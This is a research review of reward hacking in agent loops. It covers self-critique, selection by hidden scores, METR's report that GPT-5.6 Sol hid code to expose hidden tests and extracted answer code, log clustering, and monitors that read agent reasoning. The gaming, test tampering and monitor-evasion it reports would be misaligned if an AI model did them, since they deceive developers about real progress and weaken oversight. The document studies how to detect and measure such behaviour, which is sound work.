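The researchers' earlier paper, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, measured speed and solution quality instead of pass rates. It ran 100-step loops with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 on two benchmarks.

The task in KernelBench is to write faster versions of GPU kernels, the small programs that run a neural network's calculations on a graphics processor. The loop had access to each kernel's speed in isolation. The hidden measurement was the training speed of a complete model that used the kernel. A result counted as reward hacking if the kernel was faster in isolation but training failed or was no faster.

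ALE-Bench contains open-ended optimisation problems, such as scheduling and packing. The loop received a score based on a limited set of cases, while the hidden score used the full set. A result counted as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden one didn't.

By these rules, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones were reward hacking. On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible improvement and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. The paper suggests that most of the legitimate gains come from early steps, and that later steps increasingly produce changes that improve only the visible score.

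These rates include more than deliberate exploits. On ALE-Bench, the paper describes the problem as overfitting to the visible cases. Luck probably contributes too, because choosing the best visible score out of many drafts favours drafts that happened to suit those cases. On KernelBench, a good kernel may speed up training too little to measure. If a kernel accounts for 1% of training time, making it 1.5 times as fast shortens training by only 0.33%, which ordinary variation in timing could hide. The counting rule also excludes tasks with no visible improvement. More steps produce more visible improvements, so part of the rise from 26.4 to 57.8 points may come from more tasks being eligible to count.

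Even so, a developer who judged the KernelBench loops only by kernel speed, the visible score, would have reported success in many cases where training was no faster.

### Self-critique as a remedy

The earlier paper also tested whether the model could detect gaming in its own loop. At certain steps, the model received the history of drafts, code changes and visible scores, and assessed whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If it found a problem, its warning was added to the prompts for later drafts. The warning did not change the visible score, which still determined which drafts the search prioritized.

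The table gives the share of optimisations that counted as reward hacking, averaged over the three models.

| When the model reviewed the history | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

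On KernelBench, two of the four schedules reduced the rate by 17 to 19 points, and the other two didn't help. There is no obvious reason why about 15 reviews in 100 steps should help when 10 or 20 don't, so some of the difference may be chance. Reviewing each new best score makes more sense, because an exploit is most likely to enter the loop at that point. But this schedule had the worst result on ALE-Bench, raising the rate by about 21 points. The ALE-Bench figures are especially uncertain because they come from only ten problems.

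One possible explanation for the difference between the benchmarks is that a reviewer can see only some kinds of gaming in the code. If a kernel switches off part of the training calculation or works only for one input size, the shortcut is visible. But a scheduling program that happens to suit the visible cases may look like any other scheduling program, and then the reviewer has no more evidence than the loop already had.

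### Selecting agents by their hidden scores

A later study from the same company, Weco AI, found that gaming declined. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which one agent repeatedly rewrites the code of another. The rewrites change how the second agent searches, what it remembers and what its prompts contain, but not the underlying model. Each new version works on a set of programming and machine-learning tasks and sees only a public score for each. The system keeps the new version only if its solutions do better on private tests than the best previous version's.

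In an eight-day run, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The researchers then tested three versions on 38 combinations of a GPU kernel and a model that trains with it. GPU kernels had not been used in the selection.

| Agent | Share that counted as reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original version | 55% |
| Version from step 47 | 39% |
| Final version, from step 85 | 32% |
| Agent developed by human engineers | 39% |

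The decline is consistent with the earlier finding that gaming grows with more steps. In the KernelBench loops, each step selected drafts by their visible score. AIDE² selected agents by a private score, so an agent that raised the public score without real improvement was less likely to be kept. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so a system that selected by that score could have kept them.

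The size of the decline is uncertain. The percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 of the 38 combinations. If the combinations were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the fall from 55% to 32% would run from about 2 to 45 points, but they aren't fully independent because the same kernel can appear with more than one model. The tested versions also all come from a single run.

The cause is also unclear. The final version's prompts remind the model that private tests will decide its score and ask it to prefer general solutions, which might discourage gaming. The final version also has a rule against picking a draft with an unusually high score, but the rule never changed which draft it picked. Srikanth and colleagues say that their results don't identify which rewrites reduced the gaming.

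A private score also stops being fully independent once a system uses it to select rewrites, because the rewrites can start to fit the private tests. The kernel test therefore matters more than the improvement in private scores during the run. A developer who uses hidden tests to choose between versions of a loop needs another set, not used in that choice, to measure the result.

### How the counting rule changes the result

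The 55% for the original AIDE² agent isn't comparable with the 73.8% in the earlier paper. Srikanth and colleagues used a different model, ran 20 steps instead of 100, and counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but lost over half of that speedup in training, or crashed. The rule for counting reward hacking can affect the measured rate more than any difference between models or loops.

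METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

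R&D World gives the three estimates that resulted:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though all three come from the same attempts. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, and the 95% interval for the resulting 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The test suite was already near its limit, since only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6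 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The same problem can arise in a small test of a self-critique loop. Suppose that 20 loops produce 8 honest passes, 4 failures and 8 passes by exploit. The success rate is 40% if exploits count as failures, 67% if the developer discards them, and 80% if they count as successes. Reporting all three figures shows how much the result depends on how exploits are classified. The counts assume that the developer has found every exploit, because an undetected one would be recorded as an honest pass.

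METR's examples also show that hidden tests don't automatically stay hidden. An agent that can run code on the machine that stores the tests may be able to read them, and the gap would then shrink without the program improving.

### When success lies outside the text

Some goals, such as attracting more sign-ups to a website, can't be verified by testing the code. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) studied a loop with this goal, using simulated visitors. In each round, the same agent proposed a change to the sign-up pages, and a grader decided whether to keep it or return the site to its previous state.

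The simulator calculated sign-ups from whether the site had a clear sign-up button, the size of the page, the number of steps, and the length of the text. It used the same simulated visitors each time, so any change in sign-ups came from the site. The agent had no network connection to the simulator. To check this, the researchers placed a secret phrase on the simulator's network, confirmed before each run that the agent couldn't fetch it, and searched the agent's output for it after every round.

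The experiment compared three graders. The first relied on the agent's own report. The second was a stronger model that read the site's full text, the latest changes and its own past verdicts, and was told to demand evidence and reject by default. The third accepted a change only if the simulator recorded more sign-ups. Each grader controlled three loops of six rounds, for 54 rounds in all.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds. In 56% of them, sign-ups stayed the same or fell.

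| Grader | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate | J | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 100% | 0% | 0 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model reading the site | 40% | 37.5% | 0.23 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulator | 0% | 0% | 1 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The simulator's error rates are perfect by design, because its count also defined what an improvement was, so only the other two rows are informative. All the loops started from about 33 sign-ups and gained a great deal from obvious changes in the first rounds. In one loop that relied on the agent's own report, the agent described all six of its changes as improvements. The first three, which included removing steps and adding a clear button, raised sign-ups from 33 to 47, 95 and then 104. The next three, which included a customer quotation, reduced them to 98, 97 and 91.

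The stronger model made errors in both directions. It accepted a new banner section that reduced sign-ups by 23, and rejected rewrites that would have added 15 and 16. Its reasons were sensible by usual web design standards, but it had no evidence of how these visitors would respond. The agent seems to have made honest mistakes that the grader lacked the evidence to detect. Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to exploit the grader.

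One of the stronger model's recorded errors is debatable. The model rejected the removal of an email verification step because this would add unverified sign-ups, but the simulator counted the removal as a gain of 7, so the rejection was recorded as a mistake. The model judged only 18 changes (the rates in the table correspond to accepting 4 of 10 bad changes and 5 of 8 good ones), so reclassifying this one would raise its J from 0.23 to 0.35. An outside measurement can also fail to reflect what the site's owner wants, and a loop can then game that measurement too.

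### When the grader could see success

Park and Choi also ran a task in which success was visible in the site itself. The pages had to meet five requirements, including an email field, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. The agent's own report was still useless, because half of the changes it approved brought the site no closer to meeting the requirements. The stronger model made no errors on this task. In a first version of the experiment, 17% of the changes it accepted had brought no progress, but these errors disappeared when Park and Choi stopped truncating its input and let it see the latest changes and its earlier verdicts.

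Park and Choi conclude that the grader's access to evidence matters more than how good the grader is. The contrast supports this, but the two tasks also differ in difficulty, since checking five stated requirements is easier than predicting behaviour. A cleaner comparison would keep the sign-up task and give the stronger model the simulator's formula. If its errors disappeared, missing information would be the only plausible cause of them.

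Three further loops tested which part of the simulator's feedback was useful. In these loops, the agent learned only whether the simulator had accepted each change, not the number of sign-ups. They ended at an average of 110.0 sign-ups, compared with 113.0 when the agent saw the numbers. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rejecting harmful changes, although three loops are too few to rule out a moderate effect from seeing the numbers.

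The researchers describe the work as a preliminary pilot. It tested one agent on one open-ended task, with three loops for each grader. The error rates depend on the weights in the simulator. If customer quotations had attracted visitors, for example, the agent and the stronger model would both have looked better. Park and Choi therefore claim that the gap between graders exists, but not that it would be the same size in other settings. They also changed their main measure. The one in their draft plan counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, and by that definition all three graders would have made no errors, because every harmless-looking change they wrongly accepted on the sign-up task had reduced sign-ups. Counting losses is more sensible, and the paper reports both versions.

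The outside grader would also be less reliable with real visitors, because real sign-ups vary from day to day, while the simulator responded at once and without noise. At the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 15,000 visitors for each version of the page to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the sign-up rate from 10% to 11%. A site with 1,000 visitors a day would need about a month to grade one round.

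## Can clustering the sequence of steps expose a bad loop?

Hidden tests and real-world outcomes are often too slow or expensive to collect for every loop. A developer with hundreds of logs can instead group them by the order of their steps and check a few from each group. This can expose loops that circle, get stuck or stop too early, because those faults change the order of the steps. Step order alone can't expose grader gaming, because a loop that games its grader can take the same steps as one that improves its draft.

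Most of the evidence concerns agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, divides research on agent logs by purpose into detecting unusual behaviour, diagnosing failures, assessing performance and assessing trustworthiness. The main studies of step sequences predict or diagnose failed tasks, and none was designed to detect grader gaming.

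### From logs to clusters

The method has four steps.

1. Code each logged event as a symbol from a short list, such as "critique" or "small revision". Each log becomes a sequence of symbols. Separating small revisions from large ones requires a cutoff on the change between drafts, such as an edit distance of 0.10.
2. Represent the sequences in a form that a program can compare. The edit distance between two sequences works as it does for drafts, but it counts whole symbols instead of characters or words. Transition frequencies record how often each symbol follows each of the others. A finite-state machine, which is a set of states joined by permitted moves, summarises the transitions in many logs at once.
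3. Group similar logs. Hierarchical clustering starts with every log on its own and repeatedly joins the two closest groups, so it can work directly from edit distances. K-means needs a list of numbers for each log, such as its transition frequencies. The developer chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres so that the logs lie as close as possible to their nearest centre.
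4. Read several logs from each cluster and name what they have in common. The algorithm returns only group numbers, so a name such as "circling" is an interpretation. Checking the final drafts against an outside standard shows whether the cluster is bad.

### Three invented logs

Suppose three loops each summarise a bridge inspection report. The symbols for their steps are G (generate), C (critique), S (small revision), L (large revision), R (return to an earlier draft) and A (accept).

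| Log | What the revisions do | Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Improving | Add missing facts | G C L C S C A |
| Circling | Rewrite the draft, then restore the old version, twice | G C L C R C L C R C A |
| Gaming | Add headings and an unsupported assurance | G C L C S C A |

The software always runs a critique after a draft, so the logs can differ only in what follows a critique. The improving log has three critiques, each followed by a different step. The circling log has five critiques.

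| Share of critiques followed by | Improving | Circling | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large revision | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Small revision | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Return to an earlier draft | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Accept | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Five edits turn the improving sequence into the circling one. One replaces S with R, and the other four insert L, C, R and C before the final A. The longer sequence has 11 symbols, so the normalised distance is 5/11 = 0.45. The distance between the improving and gaming sequences is zero.

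Hierarchical clustering would therefore join the improving and gaming logs first and leave the circling log on its own. A developer who read one log from each cluster would find the circling loop but could easily miss the gaming one.

### Building a finite-state machine from logs

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind and uses logs from twelve public datasets. Its main example is SWE-agent, a system in which a language model searches, edits and runs code to fix reported software bugs. The study sorts the 175 different commands in 2,000 SWE-agent logs into categories such as "search" and "edit", then combines these with message types to get 24 symbols.

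They build the machine in three steps:

1. They insert every sequence into a prefix tree, in which sequences share a branch for as long as they begin the same way.
2. They merge all the points in the tree that the same symbol leads to. This leaves one state for each symbol plus a starting state, so 24 symbols give 25 states. Repeated steps become cycles.
3. They remove any transition that occurs only once in the data, unless it is the only way out of its state.

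With the six symbols of the invented logs, the machine would have seven states. The paths G C and G C L C R C would both lead to the "critique" state, even though in the longer path the loop has already gone back to an old draft. The machine's state therefore records only the latest symbol. The machine holds the same information as a table of transition frequencies, and Cho and colleagues confirm that the two predict the next step almost identically.

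The machine also provides a surprise score, which measures how unusual a log is. Let C(q, a) be the number of times that symbol a followed state q in past logs, and let |A| be the number of different symbols. The estimated probability of the next symbol is

P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + 1) / (total count for q + |A|)

Adding 1 to every count prevents a probability of zero for transitions that have never occurred. For a log of T steps, the score is the average

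surprise = −(1/T) Σ log₂ P(aₜ | qₜ)

A step with a probability of one half adds 1 bit to the sum, and a step with a probability of one eighth adds 3 bits.

Suppose 100 past loops contain 400 critiques, followed by 150 large revisions, 140 small revisions, 10 returns to an earlier draft and 100 acceptances. A return after a critique has a probability of 11/406, or 2.7%, and adds 5.2 bits of surprise, while a small revision adds only 1.5 bits. The average surprise per step is 1.5 bits for the circling log and 0.7 bits for both the improving and the gaming logs.

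### How well the machine predicts failure

To predict failure, Cho and colleagues replay each log through the machine and record several features for each state, including how often the run visited it, how long its messages were and how many errors occurred there. They add five measures of surprise and train a classifier on logs with known outcomes. On SWE-agent logs kept out of training, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.799. Across the nine datasets with usable labels, AUROC ranged from 0.703 to 0.941.

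The classifier that scored 0.799 used more than step order. It also used message lengths and error counts, which describe what happened within the steps, and it learned from labelled outcomes. Transition surprise alone scored 0.452 on SWE-agent, slightly worse than guessing. This is probably in part because successful and failed runs had very similar transitions, so an unusual log was not much more likely to come from a failed run.

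The machine's features also did only slightly better than simpler summaries of the same sequences. With the same type of classifier, symbol counts, transition frequencies and general statistics such as length together reached 0.793, compared with 0.813 for the machine's features. A developer could therefore start with the simpler summaries.

Cho and colleagues also tested whether their features were merely a stand-in for length, since failed runs tend to be longer.

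| Features | AUROC on SWE-agent |
|---|---|
| Length only | 0.659 |
| Structure only | 0.790 |
| Length and structure | 0.790 |

They conclude that the signal comes from structure. The table shows that the structural features contain information beyond length, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.790 is independent of length. In their analysis of redundant features, several structural measures, including the variety of transitions, had correlations above 0.8 with length, so adding length to them would change little. A stricter test would compare successful and failed runs of about the same length.

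### Two clusters of failed runs

Cho and colleagues used k-means to sort 1,666 SWE-agent runs, all of which had failed, into two clusters, and named each cluster.

| | "Stuck in edit loop" | "Gave up early" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failed runs | 44% | 56% |
| Length | 99 steps | 29 steps |
| Cycle rate | 0.924 | 0.755 |
| How the runs end | 50% end on an edit | 98.7% reach submission |

In a self-critique loop, the nearest equivalents would be revising repeatedly without finishing the job and accepting a wrong draft too soon. "Gave up early" is a debatable name, because an agent that submits a wrong answer may have treated the task as complete. "Submitted early" would describe the logged behavior without guessing at the reason.

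The runs labelled as stuck may have higher cycle rates mainly because they lasted longer. If the cycle rate is the share of steps that return to a state the run has already visited, a run that uses seven different states has a cycle rate of 0.93 after 99 steps and 0.76 after 29. These values are almost the same as the reported ones.

The clusters look well separated on the silhouette score, a standard measure of cluster quality. For each log, it is

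silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the log's average distance to the other logs in its cluster, and b is its average distance to the logs in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means the log is much closer to its own cluster than to the nearest other one, and a score near 0 means it lies on the border between them. The SWE-agent clusters scored 0.885.

However, a high silhouette doesn't make a clustering useful. When Cho and colleagues clustered 123 failed runs from another coding dataset, SWE-smith, the silhouette was 0.759, but one cluster held 99.2% of the runs and the other held a single outlier. In the invented example, the improving and gaming logs would each have a perfect silhouette of 1, because their distance from each other is zero.

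The experiment left out successful runs, so it also doesn't show whether clustering can separate success from failure. Telling them apart would probably be hard for the "gave up early" cluster, because successful runs also end in submission. The same difficulty arises with finished and stalled loops, which can both end with an approved draft.

### Why an F1 of 0.904 is no success

Cho and colleagues also simulated a live monitor that could stop failing SWE-agent runs early to save computing time. It flags a run mainly when the cycle rate exceeds 0.778, along with a rule about the number of different states visited. On average, it fired 32% of the way through a run, and its F1 was 0.904.

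F1 combines a monitor's precision and recall into a single score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score sounds impressive, but 84.3% of the runs failed. A rule that flags every run would have a precision of 84.3%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.914, as the paper acknowledges. Applied to 1,000 runs, the reported rates give these counts:

| | Live monitor | Flag every run |
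|---|---|---|
| Failing runs flagged | 805 of 843 | 843 of 843 |
| Successful runs flagged | 132 of 157 | 157 of 157 |
| F1 | 0.904 | 0.914 |

The monitor would have stopped about 84% of the successful runs. If a flag counts as a rejection, the monitor's discrimination (J) is only about 0.11. F1 doesn't reflect this because its formula leaves out the runs that a monitor correctly doesn't flag.

AUROC is more informative here because flagging every run doesn't raise it. Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.66 for ranking partial runs, measured at the checkpoint nearest to the monitor's average firing time. At that level, a randomly chosen failing run would rank above a randomly chosen successful one about two times in three. This is better than guessing but too weak to justify stopping runs automatically.

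A stricter cutoff may still be useful. When the monitor flagged only runs with a cycle rate above 0.957, it caught 11.3% of the failures and raised no false alarms. The test set contained only about 63 successful runs, so the true false-alarm rate could be around 5%.

### Clustering by meaning

Coding a log as symbols discards the text. An alternative is to embed each sentence or output and group those with similar meanings.

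In *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Parupudi (2025) clustered the sentences from GPT-3.5's step-by-step solutions to 1,000 school maths problems, using the HDBSCAN algorithm to find dense groups among their embeddings. Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, and it can leave isolated points unclustered. A stronger model named the groups, and Parupudi calculated the share of each group's sentences that came from a correct solution.

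Overall, 84.9% of the solutions were correct. All 26 sentences in a cluster about the total cost of items came from correct solutions, while none of the 11 sentences in a cluster about combinations with restrictions did. Parupudi calls the first cluster a reliable "reasoning mode" and the second a brittle one.

The evidence for that description is thin. Several of the 11 sentences may come from the same solution, in which case they share one outcome and aren't independent observations. The cluster numbers run to at least 172, and with that many clusters, some could differ from the average by chance. The clusters may also reflect the problem's subject rather than how the model reasoned. If problems about combinations are harder, sentences about combinations will appear more often in wrong answers even when those sentences are correct.

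A different method groups whole outputs. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) proposes running an agent repeatedly on one task, embedding its outputs and clustering them with k-means. A model names each cluster, and then a model or an expert decides which cluster is desirable. That decision labels every run in the cluster, which saves a great deal of labelling, but a mistake mislabels them all. If the model making the decision favours headings and confident wording, it could label a cluster of gaming loops as desirable.

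David and colleagues used the resulting differences between runs to improve an agent's instructions, and the agent's performance rose on four benchmarks. But the pass or fail labels in those experiments came from the benchmarks, so the gains don't show that labels from clusters would have worked as well.

A developer could also combine meaning and order by clustering the critiques by meaning, labeling each cluster with a symbol such as "request for missing facts" or "request for clearer headings", and then studying the sequence of symbols. In the invented example, these symbols might separate the improving log from the gaming one. They would fail if the critique was sensible but the revision only appeared to address it.

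### Filters for repeated calls

Finding an obvious repeat doesn't require clustering. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes STRACE, a system that searches agent logs for two structural faults: a component that keeps calling the same tool without making progress, and a sequence of calls that regularly ends in a timeout. STRACE also estimates how likely the whole task is to fail after an error in each component. It clusters the logs by these patterns and picks a few examples from each cluster, so that a model can diagnose the failures and rewrite the agent's instructions.

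With STRACE, an agent's success rate on a software-verification benchmark rose from 42.5% to 58.5%. That gain reflects the complete system, including the diagnosis and the new instructions, so it doesn't measure how accurately the filter or the clusters identified failures.

The condition about progress matters because successful runs can also repeat steps. In Cho and colleagues' data, failed SWE-agent runs contained more than twice as many loops as successful ones (54.8 compared with 25.3). But on WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites, failed runs contained fewer loops than successful ones (6.4 compared with 9.9). A rule that treated frequent looping as a sign of failure would therefore rank WebArena runs less accurately than guessing.

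A reasonable filter for a self-critique loop would flag a log when the same complaint appears in two successive critiques and the passage it refers to hasn't changed. It would pass a log with three critiques in a row that each lead to a different correction.

### Choosing symbols and clusters

The choice of symbols determines which differences the method can detect. If the invented logs used the same symbol for every revision, the circling log would look like a longer version of the improving one, because returns to old drafts would no longer be marked. With dozens of detailed symbols, many transitions would occur only once or twice, and almost every log would look unusual.

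Cho and colleagues compared their usual symbols with a coarser set that recorded only who produced each message, such as the user or the assistant. The usual symbols did at least as well on 10 of 12 datasets. The difference reached 0.05 AUROC or more only where the coarser set had three symbols or fewer. A basic self-critique loop could have this problem because its software fixes most of the order of its steps.

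Coarse symbols can also hide a missing step. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) examined a SWE-agent run in which the agent noted that it should verify its fix, recognised that it couldn't, concluded that the changes had worked and submitted them. Detailed labels revealed this pattern, which a single "submit" symbol would have hidden. For a self-critique loop, "accept after a check" and "accept without a check" could be separate symbols.

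When the wording of logs varies too much for simple rules, a model can assign the symbols. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to extract triples of agent, action and resulting state from sections of a log, then uses hierarchical clustering to merge different descriptions of the same action. Any errors the model makes in assigning symbols end up in the data, so a developer should compare a sample of its symbols with ones a person assigned.

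No formula gives the right number of clusters, k. A common method, used by David and colleagues, is to increase k until adding another cluster barely improves the fit. In one of their examples, this gave five clusters, three of which contained only one output each. A cluster of one may identify an interesting log, but it isn't evidence of a recurring fault.

The scale of each feature also affects the result. K-means compares raw distances, so a difference of 70 steps in length would outweigh a difference of 0.4 in how often a loop returns to old drafts. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation prevents this.

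To test whether the clusters are stable, a developer can repeatedly cluster random samples of the logs. If two logs land in the same cluster in 95 of the 100 samples that contain both, the grouping is stable. If they do so in about half, it is probably arbitrary. Cho and colleagues report that their machine had the same number of states in every random split of the data, but this follows almost automatically from having one state per symbol, so it doesn't show that the two failure clusters are stable.

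Finally, a developer needs to run an outside check on a sample of drafts from each cluster. As with settled drafts, this estimates the share of bad ones without identifying them. The estimate helps the developer decide which logs to inspect first, but it doesn't justify rejecting every draft in the cluster.

### Confounding by length and difficulty

A hard task can make a log longer and also make failure more likely. Long logs will then fail more often even if the extra steps help. Here is an invented example with 200 loops:

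| | Short logs that fail | Long logs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 16 of 80 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Hard tasks | 16 of 20 (80%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| All tasks | 32 of 100 (32%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Runs with long logs fail more often across all tasks, but less often among tasks of similar difficulty. A classifier trained on all tasks would therefore learn to predict failure from length, and a rule that stopped long loops early could do harm.

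In an analysis of 9,374 coding-agent runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção, this link between length and failure reversed after they controlled for task difficulty. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which cites that analysis, gives another reason to be careful about length. It examines 1,184 failed runs in a command-line environment. Half had made the error that decided their outcome by step 7, but the first visible sign of the error typically appeared at about step 16. Much of a long failed log may therefore record what happened after the mistake. A cluster named "stuck in edit loop" describes those consequences without identifying the cause.

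The most direct way to control for difficulty is to run the same task several times. Ge and colleagues do this with a method from software debugging, which looks for actions that occur more often in failed runs than in successful ones. One standard formula for how suspicious an action is, called Ochiai, is

suspicion = f / √(F × (f + s))

Here F is the number of failed runs, f is the number of failed runs that contain the action, and s is the number of successful runs that contain it. Suppose a loop runs ten times on one task and fails four times. If it returns to an earlier draft in three of the failed runs and none of the successful ones, that action's suspicion is 3/√(4 × 3) = 0.87. A critique, which occurs in all ten runs, gets 4/√(4 × 10) = 0.63.

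Ge and colleagues extend this approach with measures of how often each agent and action appears. On 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, their method identified the responsible action in only 29% of cases, though this was better than the 12 methods they compared it with. Repeated runs also multiply the compute needed, although a developer could reserve them for tasks where the first result looks suspicious.

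When repeated runs are too expensive, comparing logs of similar length from similar tasks is a partial substitute. If the logs in a cluster still have a higher failure rate than comparable logs outside it, length and difficulty are less likely to explain the difference.

### Why step order can't identify grader gaming

An AUROC for predicting task failure doesn't measure how well a method would detect grader gaming, because a loop can fail without gaming its grader, or game its grader and still produce an acceptable draft.

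*Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes a system that supervises agents by the pattern of their actions over time, without interpreting the content. Any method restricted to the six symbols in the invented logs would treat the improving and gaming loops as identical, however much data it had. Distinguishing them requires extra features, such as the grader's scores and the results of outside checks. Suppose a second grader also scores the first and last drafts:

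| Log | Gain in the loop's own score | Gain from the second grader | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Circling | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gaming | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Adding only the loop's own score wouldn't help, because it rose by 3 points in both the improving log and the gaming log. The second grader's score separates the two, but a developer who has that score can flag the gaming log without clustering. Clustering can still show what the flagged logs have in common, for example that many of the gaps between the two scores appear after critiques about presentation. If the second grader's scores help form the clusters, the developer needs a separate set of outcomes to test whether the clusters predict quality.

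No published study appears to have clustered logs of self-critique loops labeled for grader gaming. The closest work groups individual actions instead of whole sequences. *Hodoscope* (2026) compared about 7,000 actions that GPT-5 took on ordinary coding tasks with about 26,000 on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Several groups of actions appeared only on ImpossibleBench, including changing the tests and writing code for special cases. People had to interpret the groups but didn't need to list the forms of cheating in advance.

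This comparison worked because the researchers knew that one set of tasks rewarded only cheating. A developer could make a similar comparison by running some loops with a deliberately flawed grader, then looking for kinds of revision that are more common there than in ordinary loops. The result would cover only the flaws the developer planted, and a loop may exploit other flaws in normal use.

Other studies cluster information that step order doesn't contain. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) groups answers by a measure of how much reasoning the model needed, and reports that this can reveal unknown loopholes in a dataset. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) uses k-means to sort data from the model's gradients, the quantities that training uses to adjust its weights, into two clusters. An expert then decides which cluster contains the reward hacking.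 The gradient method requires access to the model's internals, which developers using commercial models usually don't have.

A direct study of self-critique loops would need several runs of each task, a measure of true quality for every draft, and a label for each loop based on how its score and true quality changed. It could then compare detectors that use step order, scores, or both, on tasks not used to train them. Until someone does this, we won't know whether adding step order to outside scores helps, or by how much.

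## Can another model find gaming by reading the log?

Another language model can read the loop's full log, which often includes the reasoning of the model in the loop, and judge whether the loop gamed its grader. Researchers call this second model a monitor. Unlike the grader, it doesn't influence the revisions.

A monitor receives the task and the log, and sometimes the grader's code or records from the computer that ran the loop. It usually returns a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the score above which a log is flagged. Some monitors instead return a yes-or-no verdict or a list of the steps at fault.

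Published results vary on how well a monitor model can detect gaming by reading the log. In one test, the monitor gave a gaming log a higher score than an honest log 97% of the time. In another, a monitor did worse than random guessing. Most of the evidence comes from agents that write code or operate software, so it applies only by analogy to loops that revise text.

### Strong detection in Terminal Wrench

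In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) started with 1,860 command-line tasks for agents, taken from public benchmarks that check the result with automatic tests. They told three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to look for ways to pass the tests without doing the task. The models found ways to do this on 331 tasks, which produced 3,632 gaming logs. The comparison logs came from 2,352 successful runs without that instruction.

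GPT-5.4 then read the logs and gave each a suspicion score. It saw every gaming log in three versions.

| Version of the gaming log | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, with the agent's reasoning | 0.97 | 82% |
| Reasoning rewritten to remove mentions of gaming | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions and their results only | 0.92 | 44% |

AUROC is the chance that a random gaming log scores higher than a random honest one. Removing the reasoning lowers AUROC only slightly, but it reduces detection at a strict cutoff by almost half. AUROC covers every possible cutoff, including ones that would flag half of all honest logs. A developer who can review only a few logs needs a strict cutoff, so the right-hand column is more useful.

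It is uncertain how much removing the reasoning hurts detection. The honest logs have the same average score (0.18) in all three comparisons, so the researchers apparently left the reasoning in them. The bottom row therefore compares gaming logs without reasoning to honest logs with it, and nobody knows how suspicious GPT-5.4 would rate an honest log without reasoning.

The labels may also make the monitor look more accurate than it is. A model classified the logs as gaming or honest, and people checked only some of them. If the labelling model and the monitor overlook the same kind of gaming, the test doesn't count it as a miss. Self-preference doesn't seem to have made GPT-5.4 lenient, since it detected its own gaming more easily than gaming by the other two models.

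Visible reasoning may not stay a dependable signal. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that monitoring a model's reasoning is fragile once training optimises against the monitor, and that the reasoning a model states doesn't always match the reasoning it used.

### Worse than chance in BenchShield

For *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) selected 456 logs from more than 31,000 public agent runs. Three annotators independently reviewed each log and judged 314 of the 456 to contain gaming.

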